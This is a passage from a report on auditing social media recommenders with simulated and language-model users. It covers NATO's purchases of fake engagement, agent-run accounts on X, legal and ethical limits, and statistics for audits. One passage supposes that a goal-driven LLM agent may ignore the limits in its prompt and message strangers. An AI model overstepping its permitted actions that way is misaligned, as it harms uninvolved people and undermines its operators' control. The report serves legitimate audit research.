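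In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a longer far-right history. An auditor who simulates people trying to clean up their feeds can use such figures to decide how long to run a test. An auditor who stopped after ten videos might wrongly conclude that the cleanup had failed.

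These bots are realistic in what they watch, but they don't adapt. The replaying bot watches the next video on its list regardless of what YouTube recommends.

### Buying engagement on seven platforms

Operators of fake accounts want to change what other people see, so their accounts must do more than watch videos. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation accredited by the alliance, has repeatedly bought fake engagement since 2019 to see whether platforms would remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the sixth of these red-team experiments, which ran from September to November 2025.

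The team published 126 posts from 28 accounts on seven platforms and bought followers, likes, views, shares and comments from ten commercial providers. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered this engagement. They then counted how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and how many of the accounts were gone after five weeks.

| Platform | Delivering accounts removed | Fake engagement remaining |
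|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70.35% |
| X | 82% | 43.41% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56.20% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79.40% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84.03% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83.13% or 68.13% |

The report gives 83.13% for TikTok in its text and 68.13% in its table, without explaining the difference. Either figure would be an improvement on 2024, when 99.85% remained.

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with about 13% in 2024. This is the unweighted average of the seven rates in the table, so the share of all 30,011 accounts removed may be different. X and the Russian social network VKontakte raise the average considerably; the other five platforms averaged 35%. The addition of Bluesky in 2025 doesn't explain the improvement, because the average without it is still 49.7%.

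Deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half of them but left all of the engagement. If a ranking still counts likes from deleted accounts, whoever ran those accounts still benefits. The video app's engineers should check whether their own system does this.

In 2025, about 76.5% of the purchased engagement arrived within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret as a sign of better defences. But if a clip's trial on the video app lasts only a few hours, removing the fake accounts five weeks later is too late to affect the result and only makes the next campaign more expensive.

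The removal rates can still improve a simulation of repeated campaigns. If a platform removes a constant share of the remaining accounts each week, an 82% loss over five weeks works out to about 29% a week, and a 4% loss to less than 1% a week. An auditor could use these two rates to simulate a strong and a weak defence and compare how often the operator has to buy replacements.

After five weeks, the team also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms. No platform removed more than a quarter of those reported, and X and VKontakte removed only 2.5% and 2%. These two had already removed most of the accounts themselves, so the remaining ones may have been harder to recognise. Their low rates therefore don't necessarily mean that they handle reports worst.

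When the team gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, the fake activity disappeared from those posts but stayed on the others. An auditor reporting a weakness should therefore hold some examples back, to check whether the company has improved its detection or only cleaned up the examples it received.

### The advertising test and an unclear bill

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also ran advertisements on five of the platforms and bought fake comments for them. After 72 hours, Instagram had more than three times as many comments as the team had ordered. X had about 25% of the comments ordered, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. TikTok did best in this test even though it had the weakest record on removing accounts, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a platform is equally good at stopping every kind of manipulation.

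The report's summary gives €252 as the cost of the advertising test, but a later passage gives the same amount as the cost of the ordinary engagement. The advertising test cost €130 for the campaigns and €121 for the comments, a total of €251, so the €252 figure probably refers to that test. This leaves the cost of the main experiment uncertain.

### From removal to ranking

The NATO experiment measures how well platforms detect and remove fake engagement. It doesn't show whether this engagement brought the posts more real viewers, which is what an auditor of a recommender most wants to know.

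To measure the effect of purchased engagement on viewer numbers, the auditor would need to compare posts that have it with similar posts that don't. For example, they could publish 40 pairs of cookery clips on a video app and toss a coin to decide which clip in each pair gets bought comments. If the clips with bought comments average 900 real viewers and the others average 600, the comments have brought in about 300 extra viewers per clip.

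The view counts may also include views from the sellers' accounts, which the auditor has to exclude. The company can do this with its internal records, but an outsider might have to estimate how many views were real. This is one reason to seek the company's cooperation even when testing on the live app.

### A language-model audit of X

The NATO team bought actions from real sellers, but auditors can also run accounts with a script or a language model. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to run accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They report deploying 1,120 agents, but according to their appendix they planned that number and only 826 accounts went into operation. These accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures (an exposure is one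 post shown to one account).

The accounts used 14 personas, which combined census data with the Pew Research Center's classification of US political views. One persona was a young Black woman in Tennessee with a bachelor's degree and left-wing views, who felt poorly represented by the Democratic Party. GPT-4o read each post as the account's persona and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

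For each persona, the researchers planned four groups of 20 accounts. One group kept the persona's own details. In each of the others, they changed one detail that X could see or infer (age, gender or location). For the woman in Tennessee, one group had birth dates that made her at least 65, but GPT-4o still played a young woman.

Let π be the behaviour set by the persona's prompt, Y an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and s₀ and s₁ the original and changed ages. The effect of the change is:

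Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

E is the average over repeated accounts. If the feed contains 6% toxic posts at the older age and 5% at the younger, Δ is one percentage point. Because π is the same in both terms, the difference comes from X's response to the age and the later effects of that response. A comparison of real people would also include differences in behaviour, since older and younger people click on different things.

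### What the accounts saw

Each account divided its time between X's algorithmic For You feed and its Following feed, which shows the newest posts first. The next table shows how much more or less often each kind of post appeared in For You than in Following. An asterisk marks a difference that could plausibly be zero.

| Content | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
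|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The changes are relative, so a 39.2% increase in toxic posts means their share rose from 3.9% to about 5.4%. Right-leaning posts became more common for both left- and right-leaning personas. Toxic posts became much more common for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning ones.

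Changing the age, gender or location had little effect on average. Two of 18 estimates initially looked significant, but neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers analysed each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and further tests suggested that the effects varied between personas. The same change may push the feed in opposite directions for different people, so the effects cancel out in the average. Morosini and colleagues treat this analysis of separate personas as exploratory because each group was small.

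The comparison between feeds is also harder to interpret than the comparison between ages. For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the table shows the effect of switching feeds, not just of ranking. GPT-4o opened the replies to 57% of posts, which is probably far more than most people do. If X's algorithm counted this as interest in heated arguments, it may have recommended more of them. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behavior could have affected the amount of amplification. The accounts were also new, and the election was an unusual time for political content.

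### Making the accounts strategic

None of these accounts was strategic in the sense used here. GPT-4o evaluated each post separately, with no memory of earlier actions and no goal for the account's future feed. The prompt described following an author as a way to see more posts like the current one, but the agents followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 actions.

Keeping the accounts' behaviour fixed was a sensible choice for measuring X's response to age or gender. If the accounts had adapted, those with different ages would soon have behaved differently, and the comparison required their behaviour to stay fixed.

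To test strategic users, an auditor would have to give each agent a goal and a memory of what its feed contained. The comparison would also have to change. Instead of varying the age while the behaviour stays the same, the auditor keeps the age the same and varies the behaviour:

G = E[U | s, π_strategic] − E[U | s, π_honest]

Here U is how well the feed serves the user's goal. Suppose 20 accounts use the original prompt for the woman in Tennessee. Another 20 have the same visible details, but their prompt gives her the goal of halving the toxic posts in her feed within ten days, and each gets a daily log of its results. If toxic posts end up at 7% in the first group and 4% in the second, steering has reduced toxic posts by three percentage points.

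A third group could get shuffled logs, as in the earlier check for learning. If their feeds also fall to 4%, the agents succeeded by using general knowledge, such as the fact that ignoring angry posts helps.

The strategic accounts will probably try different things, so the auditor won't know at first which action worked. The auditor could turn the most successful account's steps into a fixed rule and run that rule on new accounts. This would guard against mistaking luck for a real effect and produce a test that others can repeat.

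Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, come closer to such a test on YouTube. They gave simulated users viewing histories with 0%, 25% or 50% harmful videos, then ran 30 rounds in which each user got recommendations and chose a video. Before some users chose, a program moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list, while for others it replaced them with harmless ones. YouTube could learn only from what the users watched afterwards.

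The experiment tested 18 combinations of history, method and part of YouTube, with 1,000 simulated users in each. In one comparison, the harmful share of YouTube's original recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points without intervention and fell by 0.9 points when the program moved harmful videos down. Replacing harmful videos worked less consistently, and the effects were mostly on the homepage. These changes are small, but they suggest that users can influence what YouTube recommends, as well as temporarily hide harmful videos. Because the program followed a fixed rule, the experiment doesn't show how much better a user could do by adapting to YouTube's responses.

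### Agents that operate the screen

Scripted accounts can also fail when a platform changes its layout, for example by moving a button. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *AuditAgent* to use language-model agents that can cope with such changes and act on simulated preferences. The auditor demonstrates basic actions, such as searching and scrolling, and the agent learns to combine them. The agent then searches for topics that match those preferences, likes or skips what it finds, and browses the homepage while the system records the recommendations.

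Su and colleagues say this makes audits more thorough and realistic than scripted ones. But their three-page paper describes the system without reporting an experiment, so they haven't measured any gain over scripted accounts. A fair test would run both kinds of agent on the same platform, preferably before and after a redesign, and compare how many tasks they complete and how closely their choices match those of real users.

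The paper defines three measures of risk. To measure the risk of a filter bubble, the auditor compares how often a topic appears in the recommendations before and after the agent watches videos about it. If 20 of 200 recommendations are about gardening before and 70 of 200 after, the increase is 0.25, and the system reports a risk if this exceeds a threshold set by the auditor. For a strategic user who wanted more gardening videos, the same increase would be a success, so the auditor has to know the user's goal before calling it a harm.

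A second measure covers unequal exposure. The agent watches equal amounts of two topics, and the auditing system compares how often each one appears in the agent's recommendations.

The third concerns people who turn off personalisation. Su and colleagues report possible misuse of data if the mix of topics in the feed barely changes afterwards. This could be a false alarm for an agent with average tastes, because its personalised and general feeds would look alike anyway. An agent with unusual interests would give a clearer result.

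### Terms of service and the Sandvig ruling

Platforms' terms of service usually forbid sock puppets. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, three other researchers and a journalism organisation sued the United States government over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. They feared being prosecuted for breaking platforms' terms.

By the time of the main ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the only remaining claim was from Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job seekers and fake jobs. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, decided that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since the planned research was therefore not criminal, he dismissed the case as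 moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research. Eric Goldman's internet law blog still describes the ruling as a win for the researchers.

The ruling, which the consultancy DisputeSoft dates to 27 March 2020, was a limited win. DisputeSoft points out that website owners can still sue people who break their terms, and the law firm ZwillGen (2020) adds that the decision doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

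Morosini and colleagues overstate the effect of a 2018 court decision when they write that it allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms. That ruling only let part of the case continue. The 2020 ruling removed the threat of prosecution under one law, but it didn't give anyone permission to break a contract. Morosini and colleagues also worked with a law clinic, which is a better safeguard than relying on the 2018 ruling alone. An auditor in the EU can't rely on the 2018 ruling at all.

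The company's written permission is the simplest protection, but it doesn't settle every legal question. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could fully trace only four of the ten payments they made to sellers of fake engagement. One seller, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single cryptocurrency address, which raised questions about sanctions. An auditor who buys from such people also funds the business the audit is meant to expose. If the company cooperates, its engineers can produce the comments with their own test accounts, but they learn less about the accounts that sellers use.

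### Protecting real users

Accounts that only browse affect other people the least. The agents on X wrote no posts, and the team's ethics board granted the study an exemption. But the agents liked about 14,000 posts, and likes can influence what others see. Morosini and colleagues warn that agents that write posts or replies would need much more careful ethical review. This is a serious constraint for adversarial audits, since most exploits work by affecting other users.

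The NATO team bought engagement only for non-political posts. This kept the experiment out of political debate but limits the conclusions, because a platform may watch political posts more closely, particularly before an election. For the Romanian scenario, the auditor could run the campaign clips on an isolated copy and use cookery clips on the live app to measure how long fake comments stay up.

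Test content can reach the public even when its subject is harmless. The NATO advertisements received 206,234 views, and since the team expected these to come naturally, many were presumably from real people. Wilson and Mislove planned to label every fake profile and job advertisement as not real. An auditor can do the same with test clips, as long as the comparison clips carry the same label.

On the video app, a clip that passes its 500-person trial goes to 20,000 more people, so ten successful clips would reach up to 205,000 viewers. With the company's help, the auditor can record each pass and block the wider release, which limits the total to 5,000. An outside auditor would have to delete each clip as soon as it seemed to pass, and might be too late.

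The auditor should write the stopping rules before posting the first clip. For example, the test might end if a clip reaches 1,000 real viewers, starts a political argument, or leads anyone to report being upset or misled by it. If language-model agents run the accounts, separate software should enforce the limits on spending and permitted actions, because an agent pursuing a goal may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Without those limits, an agent told to get comments might send private messages to strangers.

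Before closing the test accounts, the auditor should undo their likes and follows, delete their posts, and then check that the counts have fallen. Engagement can remain after its source is gone, as it did on VKontakte and Bluesky. The company also needs a list of the test accounts so that it can keep their activity out of its training data. If it has already trained the model on that activity, it may have to retrain it. When the audit ends, the auditor should also delete any records that the analysis doesn't need, since the logs from X included the text of real people's posts and their usernames.

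## Measuring the harm, checking the result and retesting the fix

Suppose that confident falsehoods make up 31% of the video app's feed after twenty rounds under the new comment-heavy ranking. Some creators would post falsehoods under any ranking because they believe them. The auditor has to find out how much of the 31% comes from creators responding to the ranking.

### The main comparison

To find out, the auditor compares a strategic policy with an honest one, as proposed earlier for accounts on X, and gives both the same budget. The honest creators have the same hours, money and accounts, but they don't try to influence the ranking. Let Y be an outcome, such as falsehoods' share of the feed, and let B be the budget. The effect of the strategy is:

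Δ = E[Y | π_strategic, B] − E[Y | π_honest, B]

If falsehoods make up 6% of the feed with honest creators, Δ is 25 percentage points.

The honest policy and the exploit need equal budgets because honest spending can also buy exposure. Suppose a candidate's clips get 0.2% of voters' exposure if the campaign spends nothing, 0.9% if it spends €1,000 on better filming, and 2.4% if it spends the €1,000 on fake comments. The fake comments seem to add 2.2 percentage points compared with spending nothing, but honest spending would have added 0.7, so the exploit accounts for 1.5. The auditor should write a competent honest policy before the first run, since a weak one would make almost any exploit look powerful.

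The same subtraction gives both the exploiter's gain, measured in whatever the exploiter wants, and the loss to other users. Neither figure can substitute for the other. A creator might double their views with a teasing title that viewers enjoy, while a group that files false reports might silence a rival without gaining any views. An average can also hide a loss concentrated in one group. An average drop in satisfaction of 0.01 among a million viewers could be a drop of 0.10 for 100,000 first-time voters and no change for anyone else. The auditor should therefore report the loss separately for the people named in the scenario.

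The cost of an exploit includes test clips, replacement accounts and failed attempts. If an operator spends €1,000 and four clips pass the trial, each success costs €250, even if the comments on each clip cost only €8.

Time to detection is measured from the first strategic action until the company notices, but some runs end before that happens. If the company catches the operator in 60 of 100 thirty-day runs, after eight days on average, reporting "detected in eight days" leaves out the 40 runs in which the operator wasn't caught. A better report gives the share caught within set periods, such as 35% within a week and 60% within thirty days, along with the harm done before detection.

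Persistence is how long the harm lasts after the exploiter stops or loses their accounts. To measure it, the auditor removes the exploiter on a set day and lets the simulation continue. If the clips' extra exposure falls from 1.5 points to 0.75 in four days, its half-life is four days. The company may retrain its model on the fake comments, which could prolong the effect, so these runs should include at least one retraining.

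### Paired runs and independent observations

Two runs of the same ranking can end differently because chance affects who opens the app and which clips they see first. A program generates its chance events from a starting number called a random seed, and the same seed produces the same events. In a paired run, the auditor starts the strategic and honest policies from the same seed, with the same viewers and the same first clips, and subtracts one result from the other. If many viewers are offline in the first week, this affects both runs and mostly cancels out.

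Paired runs can still diverge by chance. If a strategic creator posts one extra clip, the program may use an extra random number, which changes every later chance event. Giving each viewer a separate sequence of random numbers prevents most of this. Language models are harder to control because a model on another company's servers may give different answers to the same prompt, even with the same seed.

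A run with 1,000 simulated viewers doesn't provide 1,000 independent observations, because one viewer's comment changes what the others see. With m viewers in a run and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the run is worth this many independent viewers:

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ, the correlation between viewers in the same run, is 0.05, then 1,000 viewers give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and a million viewers give barely more. The auditor therefore needs to add runs rather than viewers. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, counted each run as one observation and used 30 runs with different seeds for every condition.

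Putting strategic and honest creators in the same run can also exaggerate the effect. Suppose two creators each get 10% of the views when both are honest. If one becomes strategic and takes four points from the other, they end up with 14% and 6%. The difference between them is eight points, but the strategic creator gained only four. Running the honest and strategic cases in separate copies of the simulation avoids this problem. A live platform can't be copied, but the auditor can use topics or regions whose audiences hardly overlap.

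### How many runs are enough?

The threat model for creators seeking reach reports a problem if falsehoods' share of the feed rises by more than five percentage points, or 0.05. Suppose that in a small pilot, the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 0.20. The number of pairs needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 / 0.05)² ≈ 126

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of a false alarm if strategy has no effect, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, at 80%. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but it is estimated, and allowing for that raises the number to about 128.

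Pairing saves a lot of computing. If single-run results have a standard deviation of 0.30, an unpaired comparison needs 1,132 runs (566 of each policy), while the paired design needs 252.

However, detecting a difference only means distinguishing it from zero. With 126 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.035 on either side of the average. If the average is 0.05, the true difference could plausibly be from 0.015 to 0.085, so the auditor can conclude that strategy increases falsehoods but not that the increase exceeds the limit. Halving the margin takes 504 pairs, four times as many.

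An auditor can also calculate the interval by bootstrapping. The program draws 126 pairs of runs at random from the original 126, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, resampled individual users 1,000 times to compare recommendation methods. An audit should resample whole pairs of runs, because the users within a run affect each other.

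When the simulated user finds no exploit, the auditor can still calculate an upper bound on how often a search would succeed. Suppose 300 independent searches all fail. If each search has a probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per search. A common shortcut for approximating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of searches.

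This bound applies only to that searcher and that threat model. If the simulated operator could only buy comments, the 300 failures are not evidence about an operator who steals accounts. A 1% success rate may also not be low enough, because at that rate someone who ran 500 searches would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also assumes that the searches are independent. If they all develop from the same ten starting plans, and searches from the same plan always end the same way, the auditor has only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

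### When simulated users have to act like people

A simulated attacker doesn't have to resemble a typical attacker. If it finds steps that a real person could carry out with the stated knowledge and budget, the exploit is possible, even if nobody has tried it yet.

The simulated people who are harmed have to respond realistically, because their responses determine how much harm there is. For example, the operator needs 30 bought comments only if 4% of the trial's viewers comment. If 10% of the simulated viewers commented, the exploit would seem unnecessary. If only 1% did, the operator would need 45 bought comments, which would cost €9 instead of €6.

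*Autonomous Information Seeking* lists fidelity and controllability among the qualities of a user simulator. Fidelity means behaving and responding as real people do, and controllability means that researchers can adjust features such as demographics. Fidelity matters most for simulated viewers, while precise control over the goal and budget is more useful for a simulated attacker. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for simulated users of search systems, also notes that what a simulator needs depends on its purpose.

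### Evidence on language-model users

Many researchers haven't checked whether their simulations serve their intended purpose. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as whether people or another language model found the agents believable. About half included some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg see as progress. But these comparisons often didn't test what the simulation was for. Several studies checked the style of the agents' posts, although they aimed to learn how people react to each other and to an algorithm.

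According to the review, agents in OASIS, the social network simulator mentioned earlier, tended to follow the first like or dislike on a comment, and did so more strongly than people did. An audit with such agents could therefore overestimate how many real viewers an operator wins by buying fake early likes.

An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), reported that most of the studies relied on a single run and that none had done the sensitivity analysis needed to show which settings drove the results.

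Ye and colleagues found that the format of a prompt can change how often language models cooperate. They had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Every prompt described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and only the format varied. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was plain prose. The same change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

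An auditor who simulates strategic users writes prompts much like these. When simulating an attacker, the auditor can try several formats and keep the one that produces the worst exploit. The auditor should report the whole range of results for competing creators, because their typical behaviour matters. In a second simulation, of a social network, lengthening the recommended feed from five posts to ten increased the share of interactions between agents on the same side of a debate from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how much the agents remembered had no clear effect.

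*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents respond to a feed as theories of human behaviour predict. The researchers modelled 558 agents on real users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, all running on Qwen-8B, a small language model. The agents could read, like, repost or quote posts about the AI company DeepSeek. The researchers varied the length of the feed and the prompt's description of other users' habits.

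As expected, the agents reacted less often when they saw more posts at once. When the prompt didn't mention other users' habits, the odds of a reaction were 73% lower with 33 posts than with seven. Agents also reacted more to posts that were already popular. When the prompt described reposting as normal, reposts rose from less than 0.2% of all decisions to between 1.6% and 5.5%. If a ranking rewarded reposts, that description could change the result of an audit. Leaving out other users' habits isn't neutral either, because the agents then favoured likes.

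These results support using such agents to predict the direction of an effect, but not its size, because the study did not compare the agents with people. The p-values are probably also too small, because Peng and colleagues used ordinary regressions to analyse individual decisions as if they were independent, although agents in the same run reacted to popularity counts that other agents had produced. Peng and colleagues make no claims about real populations and recommend simulation as a complement to human data.

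Simulated users' satisfaction, which auditors often use to measure harm, can also be misleading. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users set to browse for longer also engaged with items that didn't match their tastes, apparently to keep the session going. Their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed, so an auditor using them might conclude that a feed full of clickbait satisfies people. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each simulated user a personal standard of quality to apply to every page.

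### What Moltbook shows about agents' tastes

Moltbook is a social media site whose users are autonomous AI agents, which post and comment in topic-based forums. Li and colleagues used ten weeks of its records to test nine ways of predicting which new forums an agent would join. Recommending the most popular forums placed 2.32% of the new forums that agents joined in the top ten. The best method, which used only the overlap between forums' members, placed 2.36% there, while a standard method that learned an embedding for each agent placed 1.53%. The agents' descriptions of themselves were almost useless for prediction. For example, agents that said they were interested in cryptocurrency did not reliably visit the forums about it.

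Li and colleagues suggest that Moltbook's agents may have weaker lasting preferences than people do. The evidence for this is mixed. They group LightGCN with the methods that rely on the site's structure, but it also learns an embedding for each agent, and it did as well as the best method. The study had no human comparison group on the same site. The agents also aren't simulated people, and their owners had no need to give them tastes.

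Still, the study suggests a useful check, which is to train a personalised recommender on the simulated viewers' histories and compare it with a list of popular items. If personalisation helps with real users' records but not with the simulated ones, the simulated viewers probably lack stable tastes. An exploit that ruins personalisation would then seem harmless, because personalisation wasn't helping these viewers to begin with.

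### The case for simulated people

Language models have predicted people's responses well in some studies. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test covering 70 US experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did.

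Evidence from surveys and one-off experiments may not carry over to recommenders, where the feed responds to each choice. Anthis and colleagues themselves describe a strategic game in which language models did badly. Each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and gets that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17. A thousand simulated creators who reason this similarly could miss tactics that a varied group of people would find.

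Anthis and colleagues think such problems can be solved, and they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Their reasoning fits the search for exploits well, but it gives weaker support for using simulated viewers to estimate how much harm an exploit does.

More realistic settings may help. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* reports that agents matched human preferences more closely when they had a simulated daily life, but notes that the simulation may miss rare events and sudden changes of taste. Ye and colleagues respond to the objection that every method is sensitive to its settings by noting that other fields have developed ways to deal with this. They accept that nobody can test every setting, and ask for more checks when a result will inform policy than when it only suggests an idea.

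*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies directly compare simulated and real users in interactive settings, so an auditor may have to run a comparison. In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026), people play an assigned persona, choose items from a fixed list, and then compare their choices with the record of a language-model agent doing the same task. The paper treats a single comparison as a way to find faults, not proof that the agent is realistic. For the video app, the auditor could show volunteers harmless clips with and without inflated like counts, then check whether the simulated viewers' reactions change by a similar amount.

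The platform can also be unrepresentative. Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows the test cases can adjust its system to pass them.

### From finding to fix

Once an exploit has held up in new runs, a severity rating helps the company decide how urgently to fix it. An auditor could define the levels with the limits already in the threat model:

- **High:** the harm exceeds the limit, and the actor can cause it with the stated knowledge and budget.
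- **Medium:** the harm exceeds the limit only if the actor has inside information or more money.
- **Low:** the actor gains something, but the harm stays below the limit.

A finding should move up a severity level if nobody can undo the harm, as with a misleading clip shown the day before an election. The auditor should rate confidence in the finding separately. If a severe exploit has worked only on a simulated platform, the auditor should keep its severity rating and run a quick test on the company's own software.

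The company needs enough detail to reproduce the exploit, including the version of the ranking, the exact policy, the seeds and the logs. If its engineers can't reproduce it, the simulation may have been wrong or the ranking may have changed. In the public version, the auditors can report that fake comments worked and how much harm they did, but leave out how many were needed and where to buy them. If people are already using the exploit, a long grace period leaves users exposed, so the rules of engagement should allow earlier disclosure to a regulator.

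EU law may require the largest platforms to reduce the risk, but the company usually has several ways to fix the problem. It can change how much a signal counts, restrict who can send it, or limit whose feeds it affects, as separate thresholds did for the "Not interested" collective. Automated mechanism design can help find a suitable setting, but that setting still needs to be retested.

### Retesting against a user who adapts

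The retest starts by running the old policy on the new system. If the exploit still works, the company hasn't fixed it. If it no longer works, the auditor lets the simulated user search again, once starting from the old policy and once from scratch. The new search should be as thorough as the first. If the simulated user tried 500 campaigns in the original search and tries only 50 in the new one, it may fail to find an exploit just because it tried fewer campaigns.

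Suppose the video app stops counting comments from accounts less than 30 days old. The operator's old policy of buying 40 comments per clip from new accounts, for €8 a clip, now fails almost every time. But the operator can buy the comments from older accounts instead, at an invented price of €1.50 each. This raises the cost of a clip from €8 to €60. The fix still doesn't stop this operator, because ten clips cost €600 and the budget is €1,000.

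The auditor also has to simulate honest users on both the old and new systems, because a fix can hurt them. Suppose 15% of the real people who comment on a clip joined the app within the past month. A clip with 55 real comments would have passed before the fix, but afterward only about 47 would count, and it would fail. Creators whose fans are mostly new to the app would lose the most.

A test with too few runs can miss a real loss, so finding no significant loss doesn't show that a fix is harmless. The auditor should decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. If honest creators may lose at most 5% of their views, an estimated loss of 3% with an interval from 1% to 5% passes, but the same estimate with an interval from −2% to 8% is inconclusive.

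### A model audit report

**Effect of comment weighting on falsehoods in the video app's feed**

*All details and numbers in this report are invented.*

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the new comment weight lead creators to post more falsehoods? |
| **Actors** | 1,000 creators with 20 hours a week each, who see only their own view counts |
| **Environment** | Isolated copy of the app with simulated viewers, 20 rounds per run |
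| **Comparison** | Creators who adapt to their view counts, minus creators with the same hours who don't |
| **Fix tested** | The ranking no longer counts comments that correct a clip |
| **Runs** | 126 pairs per test, standard deviation of paired differences 0.20 |
| **Limits set beforehand** | Falsehoods' share rises by at most 5 points; honest how-to creators lose at most 5% of their views |

| Result | Before the fix | After the fix, same tactics | After the fix, creators adapt again |
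|---|---|---|---|
| **Falsehoods' share, honest creators** | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| **Falsehoods' share, strategic creators** | 31% | 9% | 13% |
| **Difference (95% interval)** | 25 points (21.5 to 28.5) | 3 points (−0.5 to 6.5) | 7 points (3.5 to 10.5) |
| **Creator's gain: extra views per falsehood** | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| **Loss in viewer satisfaction (scale 0 to 1)** | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Cost: time to make one falsehood** | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
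| **Runs in which the company noticed by round 10** | 55% | 10% | 20% |
| **Share of the increase left five rounds after creators stop** | 60% | 20% | 35% |

Creators adapted to the fix by posting falsehoods that prompt questions instead of corrections. Falsehoods still increased, and the best estimate of the increase is above the 5-point limit, but the interval extends below it.

**Severity.** High before the fix. Still high after it, with moderate confidence.

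**Cost to honest users.** How-to creators lost 3% of their views (95% interval 1.5% to 4.5%), which is within the limit.

**Validity.** The simulated viewers commented at rates within one percentage point of those in the app's records. In a test with 200 volunteers, people corrected falsehoods slightly less often than the simulated viewers did, so the audit may overestimate the increase before the fix. The final difference ranged from 5 to 9 points across two language models and three prompt formats.

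After the fix, a simulated operator of fake accounts with a €1,000 budget ran 300 independent searches for other exploits and found none. The 95% upper confidence bound on this operator's probability of finding an exploit is 1% per search. The searches did not include stolen accounts.

**Not tested.** Languages other than English, changes in viewers' tastes, and the live app.

The auditor sent the full report and logs to the head of compliance on 3 March. The public version, due after 90 days, omits the wording of the most successful clips.

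We recommend delaying the new weight and reducing the value of all comments on clips that viewers report as false, then repeating the test with 504 pairs and letting the creators adapt again.
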